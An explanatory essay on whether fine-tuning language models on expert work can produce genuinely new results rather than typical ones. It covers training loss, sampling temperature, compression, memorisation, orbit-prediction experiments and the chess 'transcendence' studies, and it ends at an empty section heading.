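# Whether fine-tuning a language model on expert work can produce new results rather than typical ones

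## What does it mean to fine-tune on expert work, and what counts as a new output?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a chosen set of examples. Companies use it to make a model answer questions, keep to a house style or write code in a particular language. The examples can also be expert work, such as acclaimed novels, strong research papers or solutions to hard problems. A model trained on such work might write something nobody has written before, produce its usual material in better prose, or repeat what it has read. Experiments can help settle which of these happens, but they are hard to interpret without defining "typical" and "new", which each have more than one meaning.

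### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the most likely next token is "the", at 0.77. Repeating this a few thousand times produces a short story. The random draw is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt usually gives different text on different runs.

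A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a word other than the most likely one, without changing the model. The program raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the chance of "all" in the textbook's example rises from 44% to about 58%, while the chance of "that" drops from 8% to about 2%. At 2, "all" has a 35% chance and "that" has a 15% chance.

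A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Everything it can do comes from that training, which adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to predict a very large body of writing.

### What the fine-tuning loss rewards

Supervised fine-tuning continues that training on chosen pairs: a prompt, and the output an expert produced for it. Training lowers a number called the loss. Write x for a prompt, y for the expert output, and p(y | x) for the probability that the model would produce exactly that output given that prompt. Over N pairs, the loss is the average of minus the logarithm of that probability:

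$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The model writes one token at a time, so p(y | x) is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each of the expert's tokens, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of this product, which is a sum with one term for each token. Suppose the expert continued "So long and thanks for" with "that", and the model assigned "that" a probability of 0.08. That token adds about 2.5 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds about 0.7, and at a probability of 1 it adds nothing. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) explains, for physics problems paired with expert solutions, that lowering the loss makes the expert's solution a likely completion of the prompt, token by token. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions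 with GRAPE* (2025) points out that base models train on the same loss at a much larger scale.

The loss formula contains no measure of quality. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) writes the loss in an equivalent form, in which the target at each position is a probability of 1 for the token in the example and 0 for every other token. If the model gives some probability to a better word than the novelist chose, the loss penalises it exactly as much as if it gave that probability to a worse one. The formula would be the same for bad novels, so only the choice of examples makes the training favour good writing.

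Experts also disagree. If seven of ten experts continue the same passage one way and three another way, the loss is lowest when the model gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Training then reproduces the spread of expert practice, including any mistakes.

In reinforcement learning, the main alternative to fine-tuning on expert work, the model generates its own attempts rather than copying examples. The attempts are scored, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely, as *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) explains in comparing the two methods. An attempt that no expert has made can therefore earn the highest score.

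Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand expert pages raises the probability of those pages. It also changes what the model writes for prompts outside the training set, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Any new work would have to come from this second effect, which the loss on the training examples does not measure.

### Probable text and good text

A typical output is one that a model produces with high probability for a given prompt, whatever its quality. In everyday speech, "typical" also means of average quality, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

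When a question has one right answer that appears many times in the training text, the typical output is the best one. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*, where "Charles" is a very likely next token and "Darwin" is the most likely token after that.

*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) describes how the quality of generated text rises with its probability up to a point and then falls, a pattern that had puzzled researchers for some years. Programs that search for the most probable text tend to write dull, generic stories, and in machine translation the most probable output is often an empty string. A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable run of 100 tosses is all heads, but real runs have around 60 heads. Similarly, text made only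 of the most probable words is unlike anything people write.

Meister and colleagues tested how a text's quality relates to its probability under the model. They generated stories and news summaries by several sampling methods, had people rate them, and measured how surprising each text was to the model, using the same negative log-probability as the fine-tuning loss. Well-rated texts clustered near the model's average level of surprise, while poorly rated ones tended to be less surprising than that. The story model was a version of GPT-2, which is tiny by present standards, so the exact relationship may not carry over to current systems. But quality and probability still have to be measured separately in those systems.

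Which outputs are typical also depends on the model. A model fine-tuned on prize-winning novels might write a good page nearly every time, and those good pages would be its typical output. This would be an improvement in quality, but it wouldn't show that any page contained something new.

### Three senses of "new"

An output is new to the model if the model would rarely have produced it before fine-tuning. It is new relative to the training text if it neither appears there nor closely paraphrases anything there. It is new to the field if it is a correct or valuable result that nobody had published or known.

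An output can be new for a model and still be an exact copy of existing text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that before fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words from their 81 copyrighted test books, whereas models fine-tuned on novels reproduced passages of more than 460 words verbatim. That is a large change in what the models produce, but the passages had been in print for years.

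Output that is new relative to the training text is far more common and usually unremarkable. If someone asks any chatbot for a letter thanking a particular aunt for a particular teapot, the result will probably match the training text for no more than a phrase or two at a time. The model needs no fine-tuning to write this letter, and the letter doesn't introduce a new way of writing thank-you letters.

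The third sense is the one people care about in research, and mathematics offers the clearest examples. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online index of the many problems Paul Erdős left unsolved. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes that problem as the first in the index that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution found. A forum participant known as KoishiChan, who had often found older solutions to problems that AI was said to have solved, searched for one here and found none. The paper notes that an older solution may still exist, since nobody can prove that it doesn't.

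A result that is new to the field will nearly always be missing from the training text too, because any solution in that text had already been published. But it may not be new for the model. The model may have been able to produce a proof easily without further training, and the proof may have remained unknown because nobody had asked for it. So a discovery by an AI system does not by itself show that fine-tuning made the difference.

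Some solutions that look new turn out to have been published already. The index of Erdős problems listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open at the end of October 2025, but "open" can mean only that the person keeping the list knows of no solution. Sawhney and Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), report finding published solutions to ten problems that the index had not marked as solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an attempt on 700 listed problems that addressed 13 of them. Five of the solutions seemed new, and the other eight problems already had answers in print. The same paper draws on a community wiki that tracks AI work on the Erdős problems. The wiki lists about 60 solutions that AI systems produced without significant human help and for which nobody has identified comparable literature, and about 25 more for which somebody later found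 it. Volunteers compiled these records from very mixed attempts, so they don't give a success rate, but on those counts close to three in ten apparent discoveries had a predecessor. Outsiders can seldom check whether the model had read the earlier work.

Neither of the first two senses requires the output to be good. There are about 10^94 possible sequences of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, so a random one is almost certainly new, but it will also be gibberish. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this effect when they raised the temperature of a small open model writing stories and lines of poetry. The share of word sequences absent from the training text kept rising, but quality eventually fell enough to outweigh the gain. For this reason, their measure of novelty, one of several that researchers use, counts originality and quality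 together.

### The copier and the learner

Many people's first thought is that a model trained to copy examples cannot do better than those examples. The fine-tuning loss gives this view some support, since no output can score better than the expert's own text. In a 2023 interview, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that predicting the next token can perhaps match human performance but never pass it. Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Alberta, has a more specific version. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he contrasted language models with an infant crawling about and examining its toys. By trying things and seeing what happens, the infant gains knowledge that nobody had before, while a model trained on human text has only what people already wrote.

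The opposite intuition comes from students, who can learn the methods behind a teacher's worked examples and apply them to cases the teacher never tried, or apply them faster and with fewer mistakes. Sutskever made a similar argument in reply to Patel. He said that to predict people's words well, a model has to capture something of the thoughts and ideas that produced them, and that it might then extrapolate to how a person with much greater insight would act, even if no such person exists.

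In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting a writer can demand more ability than the writer had. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote "8633, 89, 97" could pick the primes first and multiply them. A model that has seen only "8633" must factor it to predict what follows, which is harder. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* makes a similar case with Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets without finding the laws they follow. A model trained to predict the next entry in his journal would do better if it worked out those laws.

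Both examples concern what training rewards. They don't establish what a given model achieves, and *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* treats whether present methods are adequate as a separate question. Readers who commented on Yudkowsky's essay made the same distinction, and some accepted his conclusion but rejected the step that led to it. Sutskever sounded more guarded when he talked to Patel again in 2025, and suggested that poor generalisation might help explain why models do so much better on tests than in real use.

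The view that a model trained by copying cannot exceed the people it copies also has a weakness. We can infer little about how a model works internally from the fact that it was trained to copy. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) calls this inference a confusion of levels, and argues that people also predict their own next sensations, which doesn't settle how they think. There are also formal results on when an imitator outperforms everyone it imitates, so the view is too strong as a general law.

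Fine-tuning on expert work is a harder test for the learner's side than the primes or the planets. Those arguments are about training on enormous quantities of text, where learning a rule improves many predictions. With only a few hundred papers or novels, a model can lower its loss a good deal by picking up vocabulary, layout and tone. Published proofs also leave out the failed attempts, and novels leave out the discarded drafts, so to learn the method, a model has to infer it from the finished work.

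## What can a model infer from compressed human text that nobody wrote down?

A finished proof or novel contains only part of what its author knew. A model trained on it could recover some of the rest, because learning any pattern that helps predict the text lowers the training loss, even if the author never mentioned that pattern. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it into a small file, so comparing file sizes makes it easier to see when a model gains more from finding a hidden rule than from storing the examples.

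### Why prediction is compression

A program can use a language model to compress text by a method called arithmetic coding. It first divides the line from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. After "So long and thanks for", the token "all" gets a stretch of length 0.44 and "that" gets 0.08. The program selects the stretch for the token that actually comes next, divides it among the candidates for the following token, and repeats this to the end of the text. The length of the last stretch is the product of the probabilities of all the selected tokens, which is the model's probability p for the whole text. The compressed file is a binary number that falls inside this stretch. To recover the text, a second program runs the same model and uses the number to retrace the divisions.

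Each extra binary digit, or bit, halves the range in which a number can lie, so picking out a stretch of length p takes about this many bits:

$$\text{code length} \approx -\log_2 p$$

The word "all" takes 1.2 bits to encode and "that" takes 3.6. This number of bits is the loss that fine-tuning minimises, apart from the base of the logarithm, so halving the loss on a text also halves the size of its compressed file.

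In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model trained mainly on text, to compress patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, which is designed for images, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, which is designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3%. Much smaller models trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the image data. Chinchilla had evidently learned ways of predicting that also work on images and audio.

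### A table of sums and a list of birthdays

Suppose a file lists the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. It has a million entries, each with one of 1,999 possible values, so storing them one by one takes about 11 bits per entry, or 11 million bits in total. Sums near 1,000 are more common than extreme ones, but giving them shorter codes saves only about 3%. A two-line Python program that prints the whole table is 54 characters long, or 432 bits.

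Changing the program's two limits lets it produce sums that the table lacks, such as 4,321 plus 8,765. Other rules also fit the table, including one that adds correctly up to 999 and gives zero for anything larger, but that rule takes extra code. A compressor that looks for the shortest description would therefore choose ordinary addition and get the unseen sums right.

A list of a million random birthdays has no such rule. Each birthday takes about 8.5 bits to store, and knowing 999,999 of them doesn't help predict the last. Delétang and colleagues included random data in their tests as a check. The common compression program gzip left it at 100% of its original size, and compressing it with the language model Llama 2 made it 3% larger.

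Human text contains both kinds of material. Grammar is like the table of sums, and the birth dates in biographies are like the random list.

The comparison with a shortest description is imperfect because the training loss counts the bits needed to encode the text but not the size of the model. Delétang and colleagues found that the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but including the model brought the total to 14 times the original size. A model that has stored all 11 million bits of the table can have the same loss on it as a model that has learned to add, even though only the latter can add larger numbers.

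### How much a model can store

If the loss doesn't penalize storage, limited capacity is the main thing that stops a model from storing everything. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity by training small models on random strings of tokens. These strings contain no rule, so any improvement over guessing had to come from storage. As they added data, the amount each model stored rose and then levelled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter (a single model weight). Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

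The figure depends on the set-up. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimated about 0.8 bits using random labels and its own small models.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with about three million parameters could store the whole table of sums without learning to add. A model a tenth that size would have to learn some regularity in the sums or get many of them wrong.

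Large language models can't memorize most of their training text, so they have to predict it mainly from patterns that many passages share. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. If their estimate of capacity per parameter holds for a model that large (they measured it only up to 20 million parameters), the model can store about one five-hundredth of a bit per token, which is enough to keep only a tiny fraction of the text word for word.

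The same team saw signs of this change when they trained small models on web text. Predictions on unseen text got worse as the training set approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once the set exceeded it. The team suggests this may be because a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages. With the largest training sets, the models completed passages from the training text no more often than passages they had never seen. However, the team had removed duplicates from the training text. Ordinary training text contains many copies of popular books, which probably helps models recite them.

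A model fine-tuned on expert work has room to memorise it. Three hundred research papers of 10,000 tokens each contain three million tokens. Even at a generous 10 bits per token, that is 30 million bits, or about a thousandth of the estimated capacity of the 8-billion-parameter model. Earlier training has already used much of this capacity, but storing so little more would take only small changes to the weights. The model therefore won't have to work out how the researchers think to save space. It may still generalise, because the base model already contains many patterns, and strengthening one of them can lower the loss on hundreds of pages at once.

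### What the written record leaves out

The table of sums contains everything needed to find its rule, but human writing records people's conclusions much better than how they reached them.

Many published proofs depend on an unexpected step, such as introducing a function whose purpose becomes clear only a page later. A model gives this step a low probability, so it takes many bits to encode. The mathematician may have found it after weeks of trying other things, and a model that could carry out a similar search would predict it better. To that extent, training on finished proofs rewards learning to search. But a model can also lower its loss by memorising the step or by noticing that papers in the area often use it, and both are easier.

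Some of the missing history can't be recovered. Two mathematicians can reach the same proof by different routes, and readers can't tell from the proof which route each took. This may not matter much, since a model only needs a route that works. Unpublished failures do more harm. If forty groups try a method and only the two that succeed write it up, the method will look reliable in the literature. A model trained on that literature will predict success too often, unless some of the other groups described their failures in a thesis or on a forum.

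Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, works through the effect of incomplete records in a simple mathematical model. A question has features q₁ to qₚ, each equal to 1 or −1, and the true answer is a weighted sum of them:

$$a = q_1 w_1 + q_2 w_2 + \dots + q_p w_p$$

A person estimates the unknown weights from the answers they have observed, and a computer estimates them from the answers the person writes down. If both start with the same assumptions and the person records every observation, the computer reproduces the person's beliefs exactly, including any errors. If the person records only some observations, the computer generally does worse than the person on questions outside the record. This result is about averages in a very simple setting, but research papers and novels clearly record only some of what their writers observed.

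### Better priors and tacit knowledge

Cunningham also describes five ways a computer might still outperform the people it learns from. Three pool many answers to average out noise, combine specialists, or fill the gaps between them. The other two, better priors and tacit knowledge, could work even with one author.

A prior is what a learner assumes before seeing the data. One learner might assume that similar dates have similar values, and another that values repeat in cycles. If the values do repeat, the second learner will make better predictions from the same data. A model trained on old astronomical records might find a cycle in them that no astronomer had noticed.

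The prompt determines whether a model's answer would show that it had found the cycle. Cunningham compares two prompts. Asking where Venus will be on 16 June calls for the answer an astronomer of the time would have given, mistakes included. If the model is instead given the start of a report, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it has to supply an observation, so a model that had found the cycle should give the planet's true position.

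Cunningham says he knows of no clear case of a language model beating people through better priors. The nearest precedent he gives is 1950s research in which simple statistical formulas outperformed experts at clinical judgment. Those formulas used a handful of measurements, which are much easier to work with than free text.

The Venus prompts also suggest where to look for knowledge that the writers lacked. A model can get better at predicting Tycho Brahe's journal by finding laws that Brahe didn't know, since the planets determined the numbers he wrote down. The measurements in a research paper likewise depend on what was measured, but the discussion section mostly reflects what the researchers believed, and a model that predicts it well has learned their beliefs. Each sentence of a novel depends almost entirely on the novelist's mind and culture, although a novelist who observes people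 closely may record patterns of behaviour they can't explain.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot state. Most readers can recognise a gripping story but could not write one or explain why it is gripping. Cunningham suggests that a model could learn such judgment from many examples, and a program could then search for the text that the model rates most highly. As evidence he cites a project that trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. Readers preferred the project's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He warns that the comparison may be unfair, because the raters worked from explicit criteria that the human summarisers may not have been trying to meet.

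That project used ratings, which show both what people think is better and what they think is worse. Finished expert work shows only what the expert thought was better, so a model fine-tuned on a novel has to infer what its author would have rejected.

### The blurry JPEG

The best-known argument that compression yields little understanding is *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. He describes a Xerox photocopier that saved space by storing a single copy of any parts of an image that looked alike. When it copied a house plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, it labelled all three 14.13. Chiang argues that ChatGPT compresses the web in a similar way, keeping the gist but losing the exact words and filling the gaps with plausible material that may be false. In his view, people mistake this rewording for understanding because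 a student who puts an idea in her own words has usually understood it.

Chiang accepts that the best way to compress a file of a million arithmetic examples would be to work out the rules and write a calculator. But he objects that GPT-3, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had not worked out the rules. It could nearly always add or subtract two-digit numbers, but it got only about 10% of five-digit problems right, and its errors suggested that it wasn't carrying the 1. Explanations of carrying are common on the web, so the rule was in the model's training data, but the model still could not apply it.

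GPT-3's errors on five-digit sums showed that a model can be trained on a very large amount of text and still fail to learn a simple rule. Compression may help explain why. A rule saves bits only when the text uses it, and five-digit sums are rare on the web, so learning to carry would have shortened the compressed text very little. But these errors are a poor guide to what later models can do, as the solutions to Erdős problems show. Those solutions don't prove that compressing text was enough, since developers now also use reinforcement learning.

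Chiang also said his analogy would stop applying if models produced text as good as the text they learned from. He suggested that companies' willingness to train new models on model-generated text would be a sign of this. Developers now often do so, a practice called distillation, though they usually select the outputs first. By his test, the analogy fits less well than it did.

Computational Complexity's blog post *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) compares training a model to making orange juice concentrate. It treats everything people have written as one random sample of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from the juice, and generating text puts some back. This explains better than the JPEG comparison does why a model can write a competent letter that nobody has written before. It leaves open whether the model contains any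 principle that the writers did not know.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the Brahe example in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter model to predict each planet's next position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its predictions scored above 0.9999, including for solar systems it had not seen.

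The researchers then used fine-tuning to find out what the model had learned. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The researchers gave the model the correct forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system and trained it to predict the rest. If it had already been using something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and had a program search for a formula that matched its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none made physical sense. Three did not include distance. When the researchers gave a simple predictor the true masses and positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law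 all five times.

They also ran a small test, covering five solar systems, on three commercial models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's path and the force at 10 of 450 points, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other points were poor. The models had certainly been trained on text about Newton's law, so their difficulty was in recognising that it applied.

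Experiments with the board game Othello gave a similar result. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always chose legal ones. After fine-tuning to reconstruct the board, some put pieces in the wrong places but got the set of legal next moves exactly right. They had kept enough information about the position to predict the next move. The earlier training still helped with new tasks. A model first trained to predict moves could tell which colour had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same design without that training.

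Vafa and colleagues show that a model can predict nearly perfectly without learning the law behind the data. Their experiment doesn't rule out that prediction can lead to such a law, partly because their data could be predicted well without it. They left out the planets' gravitational pull on one another, so each orbit was an ellipse that Kepler's geometric rules were enough to predict. Kepler used those rules to describe the orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them.

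In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the original model received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, so the model had to learn which positions were close together, and it did so only roughly. The new study used ordinary numbers instead, added some noise during training, and simplified the task. When a model was given 100 earlier positions, the researchers could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly from its internal activity. When it was given only two, they could read the force almost perfectly. Newton's law needs only two recent positions to predict the next one, so this limit favoured a solution based on force, but it also made the predictions less accurate. When the model was trained to minimise its errors with all the data available, it learned Kepler's solution.

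Even the model that tracked force did not output a law. Liu and colleagues found the force by checking whether the model's internal activity matched a quantity they had calculated from Newton's formula, a method that works only when somebody already knows the law.

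## Can a model that only imitates outperform the people it imitates?

A model trained on many people's work might outperform each of them, even without discovering a law of nature, because different people make different mistakes and the model can make fewer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *Transcendence*, worked out when it can happen, and tested it on chess.

### A perfect imitator is only average

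Zhang and colleagues imagine k experts answering questions, with each question going to an expert picked at random. Every answer earns a score, and R(f) is the average score of f over a set of test questions. Transcendence means that the trained model, written f̂, scores higher than the best of the experts f₁ to fₖ:

$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_{i} R(f_i)$$

They then give the model unlimited training data and the ability to fit any pattern. Under those conditions, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities:

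$$\hat{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Sampling from this model at a temperature of 1 is equivalent to picking an expert at random and asking her. Suppose that in any position, three chess players find the best move with probabilities of 50%, 60% and 70%. The model finds it 60% of the time, which is the average of the three. An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so a perfect imitator at this temperature never outperforms the best expert. A bigger model or more games wouldn't help, because the proof holds even for a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited games.

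When the temperature is lowered to near zero, the model nearly always picks the most probable answer, which is the one the experts give most often, so in effect it takes a vote among them. If the three players spread their errors over many different moves, the best move wins every vote and the model plays it. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model outperforms the best expert at some low temperature exactly when this vote does.

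A model can outperform even a single person it imitates, because lowering its temperature works like taking a vote among that person's choices. Suppose a player knows which of five moves is best but plays at random half the time. She plays the best move 60% of the time and each of the others 10%, so a model trained on her games will always play the best move at a low enough temperature.

A vote can also find the right answer when only one person knows it. Suppose ten specialists each know a tenth of a subject, and on everything else they guess among ten possible answers. On any question, the right answer gets 19% of the replies (10 points from the specialist who knows it and 9 from lucky guesses), while each wrong answer gets 9%. The vote therefore scores 100%, compared with 19% for a specialist working alone.

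Both examples depend on people making different errors. If most players share a wrong idea, a low temperature makes the model repeat their error every time. "Transcendence" is also a grand name for an old effect, since machine-learning researchers have combined weak models by vote for decades. The new finding is that a model trained only to imitate has already learned the equivalent of a vote, and lowering the sampling temperature is enough to produce the majority's choice.

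### The chess test

The team trained networks of 50 million parameters on games from the chess site Lichess. Each game was a string of characters recording the moves and the result. The networks never received the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and a third on games by players up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels of difficulty. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

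At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They outperformed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. The team took 100 games played by the network trained on the weakest players and compared its low-temperature moves with those it would have made at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to about 40%, but in some positions the gain was more than five points. That fits how weak players tend to lose, playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder. The network also chose the move Stockfish ranked first 30% of the time at the lower temperature,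 up from 23% at a temperature of 1.

Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because its players were too much alike. They measured how widely players' choices varied in positions that came up often, and found the most variation among players rated up to 1000, less among those up to 1300, and the least among those up to 1500. In their view, a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. Most players at 1500 fail to understand the same things, so a vote among them can't make up for what they don't understand.

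The team's explanation is plausible but is based on three networks. A network this small, playing without a board, may instead be unable to get much beyond 1500 whatever games it copies. Both networks that improved stopped at around that level. A separate simulation gives the team's explanation some support. Five artificial experts sorted data into ten classes, and the researchers controlled how much the experts differed. The model beat the best expert when the differences were large and the temperature was low.

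The need for varied errors is a problem when fine-tuning on excellent work, because acclaimed novelists and careful mathematicians have already revised out many of their slips, leaving fewer for a vote to remove. A vote also needs several choices made in the same context. In chess, nearly every position after about move 15 is new, so the network has to treat similar positions as if they were the same. In a novel or a research paper, hardly any two passages share a context even at the start. Similar passages are more likely to share phrasing and structure than the idea that made one of them good.

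### A brilliant move loses the vote

Suppose that in some position the experts play a sound move 40% of the time and a brilliant move 1% of the time. The remaining 59% goes to ten different blunders, at 5.9% each. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales. The sound move's 0.4 becomes 0.16, the brilliant move's 0.01 becomes 0.0001, and each blunder's 0.059 becomes about 0.0035. These add up to about 0.195, and dividing by that total gives the third row of this table:

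| Temperature | Sound move | Brilliant move | Ten blunders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 3.2% | 77% |
| 1 | 40% | 1% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 0.05% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 0.00004% | 0.5% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the model plays much better than the experts, but it plays the brilliant move about a twentieth as often as they do. It improves by playing more typical moves, which makes both the blunders and the brilliant move rarer because few experts choose them.

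Raising the temperature to 2 makes the model play the brilliant move three times as often, but more than three-quarters of its moves are then blunders. Temperature changes the gaps between probabilities but not their order, so no setting can make a 1% move more likely than a 40% one.

Whether lowering the temperature helps depends on how much a brilliant move is worth. If a blunder scores 0 points and a sound move scores 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the average score unless a brilliant move is worth more than about 44 points. Few chess moves are worth that much, but one important research result can easily be worth more than 44 competent papers, in which case the same change would lower the average.

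Someone who can recognise the brilliant move can also sample the model repeatedly and pick it out. The move has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples at a temperature of 1, but only a 5% chance at 0.5. The ability to recognise it has to come from something other than imitation, and in mathematics or fiction, recognising brilliant work may be the hard part.

The result also depends on which experts play the brilliant move. If every expert finds it 1% of the time, the low-temperature model beats them all on average. But if one grandmaster in a hundred always finds it and the others never do, the model does worse than she does in that position, because it plays the move the other 99 favor. A model fine-tuned on a large and mixed collection of good work could fail to reproduce its best contributor's work for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues write that the effect they studied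 is no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert.

In long texts, the program applies the temperature to one token at a time, which differs from making whole answers more typical, as Karan and Du (2025) point out in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Suppose one opening word leads to a single answer with a probability of 0.4, and another leads to three answers with a probability of 0.2 each, or 0.6 in total. At a temperature of 0.5, the program compares 0.4 squared with 0.6 squared, so it picks the second opening 69% of the time, even though the likeliest full answer starts with the first. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers instead would favour the first opening, with 57%.

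Karan and Du built a sampler that approximates this second method. With it, and without further training, small base models performed nearly as well as versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science questions, and sometimes better. So sharpening a model's own probabilities can greatly improve results in language as well as in chess, at least where questions have checkable answers. The sampler still favours answers to which the base model already assigns high probability.

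### Following the right expert

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform the people it imitates. The first is voting, which the paper calls skill denoising. The second is skill selection, where the model answers each question as the relevant specialist would. The third is skill generalisation, where it combines what several specialists know to answer a question that none of them could. These closely match the three kinds of pooling on Cunningham's earlier list, which he calls noise, specialisation and interpolation.

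To test the three separately, Abreu and colleagues built a fictional world from a network of linked facts derived from Wikidata, a public database. They replaced the real names with invented ones so that a model could learn about this world only through fine-tuning. Each simulated expert had its own version of the network, with some facts correct and others replaced by believable errors, such as the wrong country or person. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 on short paragraphs that these experts "wrote" in a fixed format.

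In the denoising test, the experts made independent errors. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most probable answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single expert.

People who know little about a subject tend to pick up the same misconceptions. Selection can still let a model outperform the people it imitates if they write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of questions on each subject, both score 60%. If each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates the text at a temperature of 1 would get 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%, on both subjects. If they had written equally about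 both, it would score 60%. If each had written 80% of the text on the other's subject, it would score 42%.

This doesn't contradict the proof that a perfect imitator can't transcend. That proof sends each question to a random expert, whatever the subject. Abreu and colleagues drop this assumption and show that for a model to beat two experts, a and b, through selection, the following must hold:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

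Here rₓ(fₐ) is a's expected score on question x, and g(a | x) is the probability that text about x comes from a. The first bracket is positive when a is better on the question, and the second when a writes more about it. Their product has to be positive on average, so people must tend to write more on questions they are better at. In the example, both differences are 0.6 on legal questions and −0.6 on cryptography, so the product is 0.36 in both cases.

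The researchers divided the invented world's facts into 5,000 areas and gave the experts different strengths. Each expert had only 1% or 10% of the facts right. The fine-tuned model came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own areas. Its accuracy fell as the experts strayed from those areas.

Cunningham makes the same point about ordinary language models, which answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about astrology like an astrologer. He also suggests that if two people wrote down guesses about everything, a model trained on both would probably learn the average of their beliefs, and would then do worse than each person on the questions that person had studied.

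Companies often fine-tune models on answers written by paid workers who are not specialists. Cunningham says this improves most test scores but may also teach a model to answer as those workers would, instead of using rarer knowledge from its earlier training. By his argument, fine-tuning on specialists' work should make a model more likely to use that knowledge. The model could then give better answers without learning anything new about the subject, because it would imitate the better-informed writers in its earlier training data.

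### Combining what different people know

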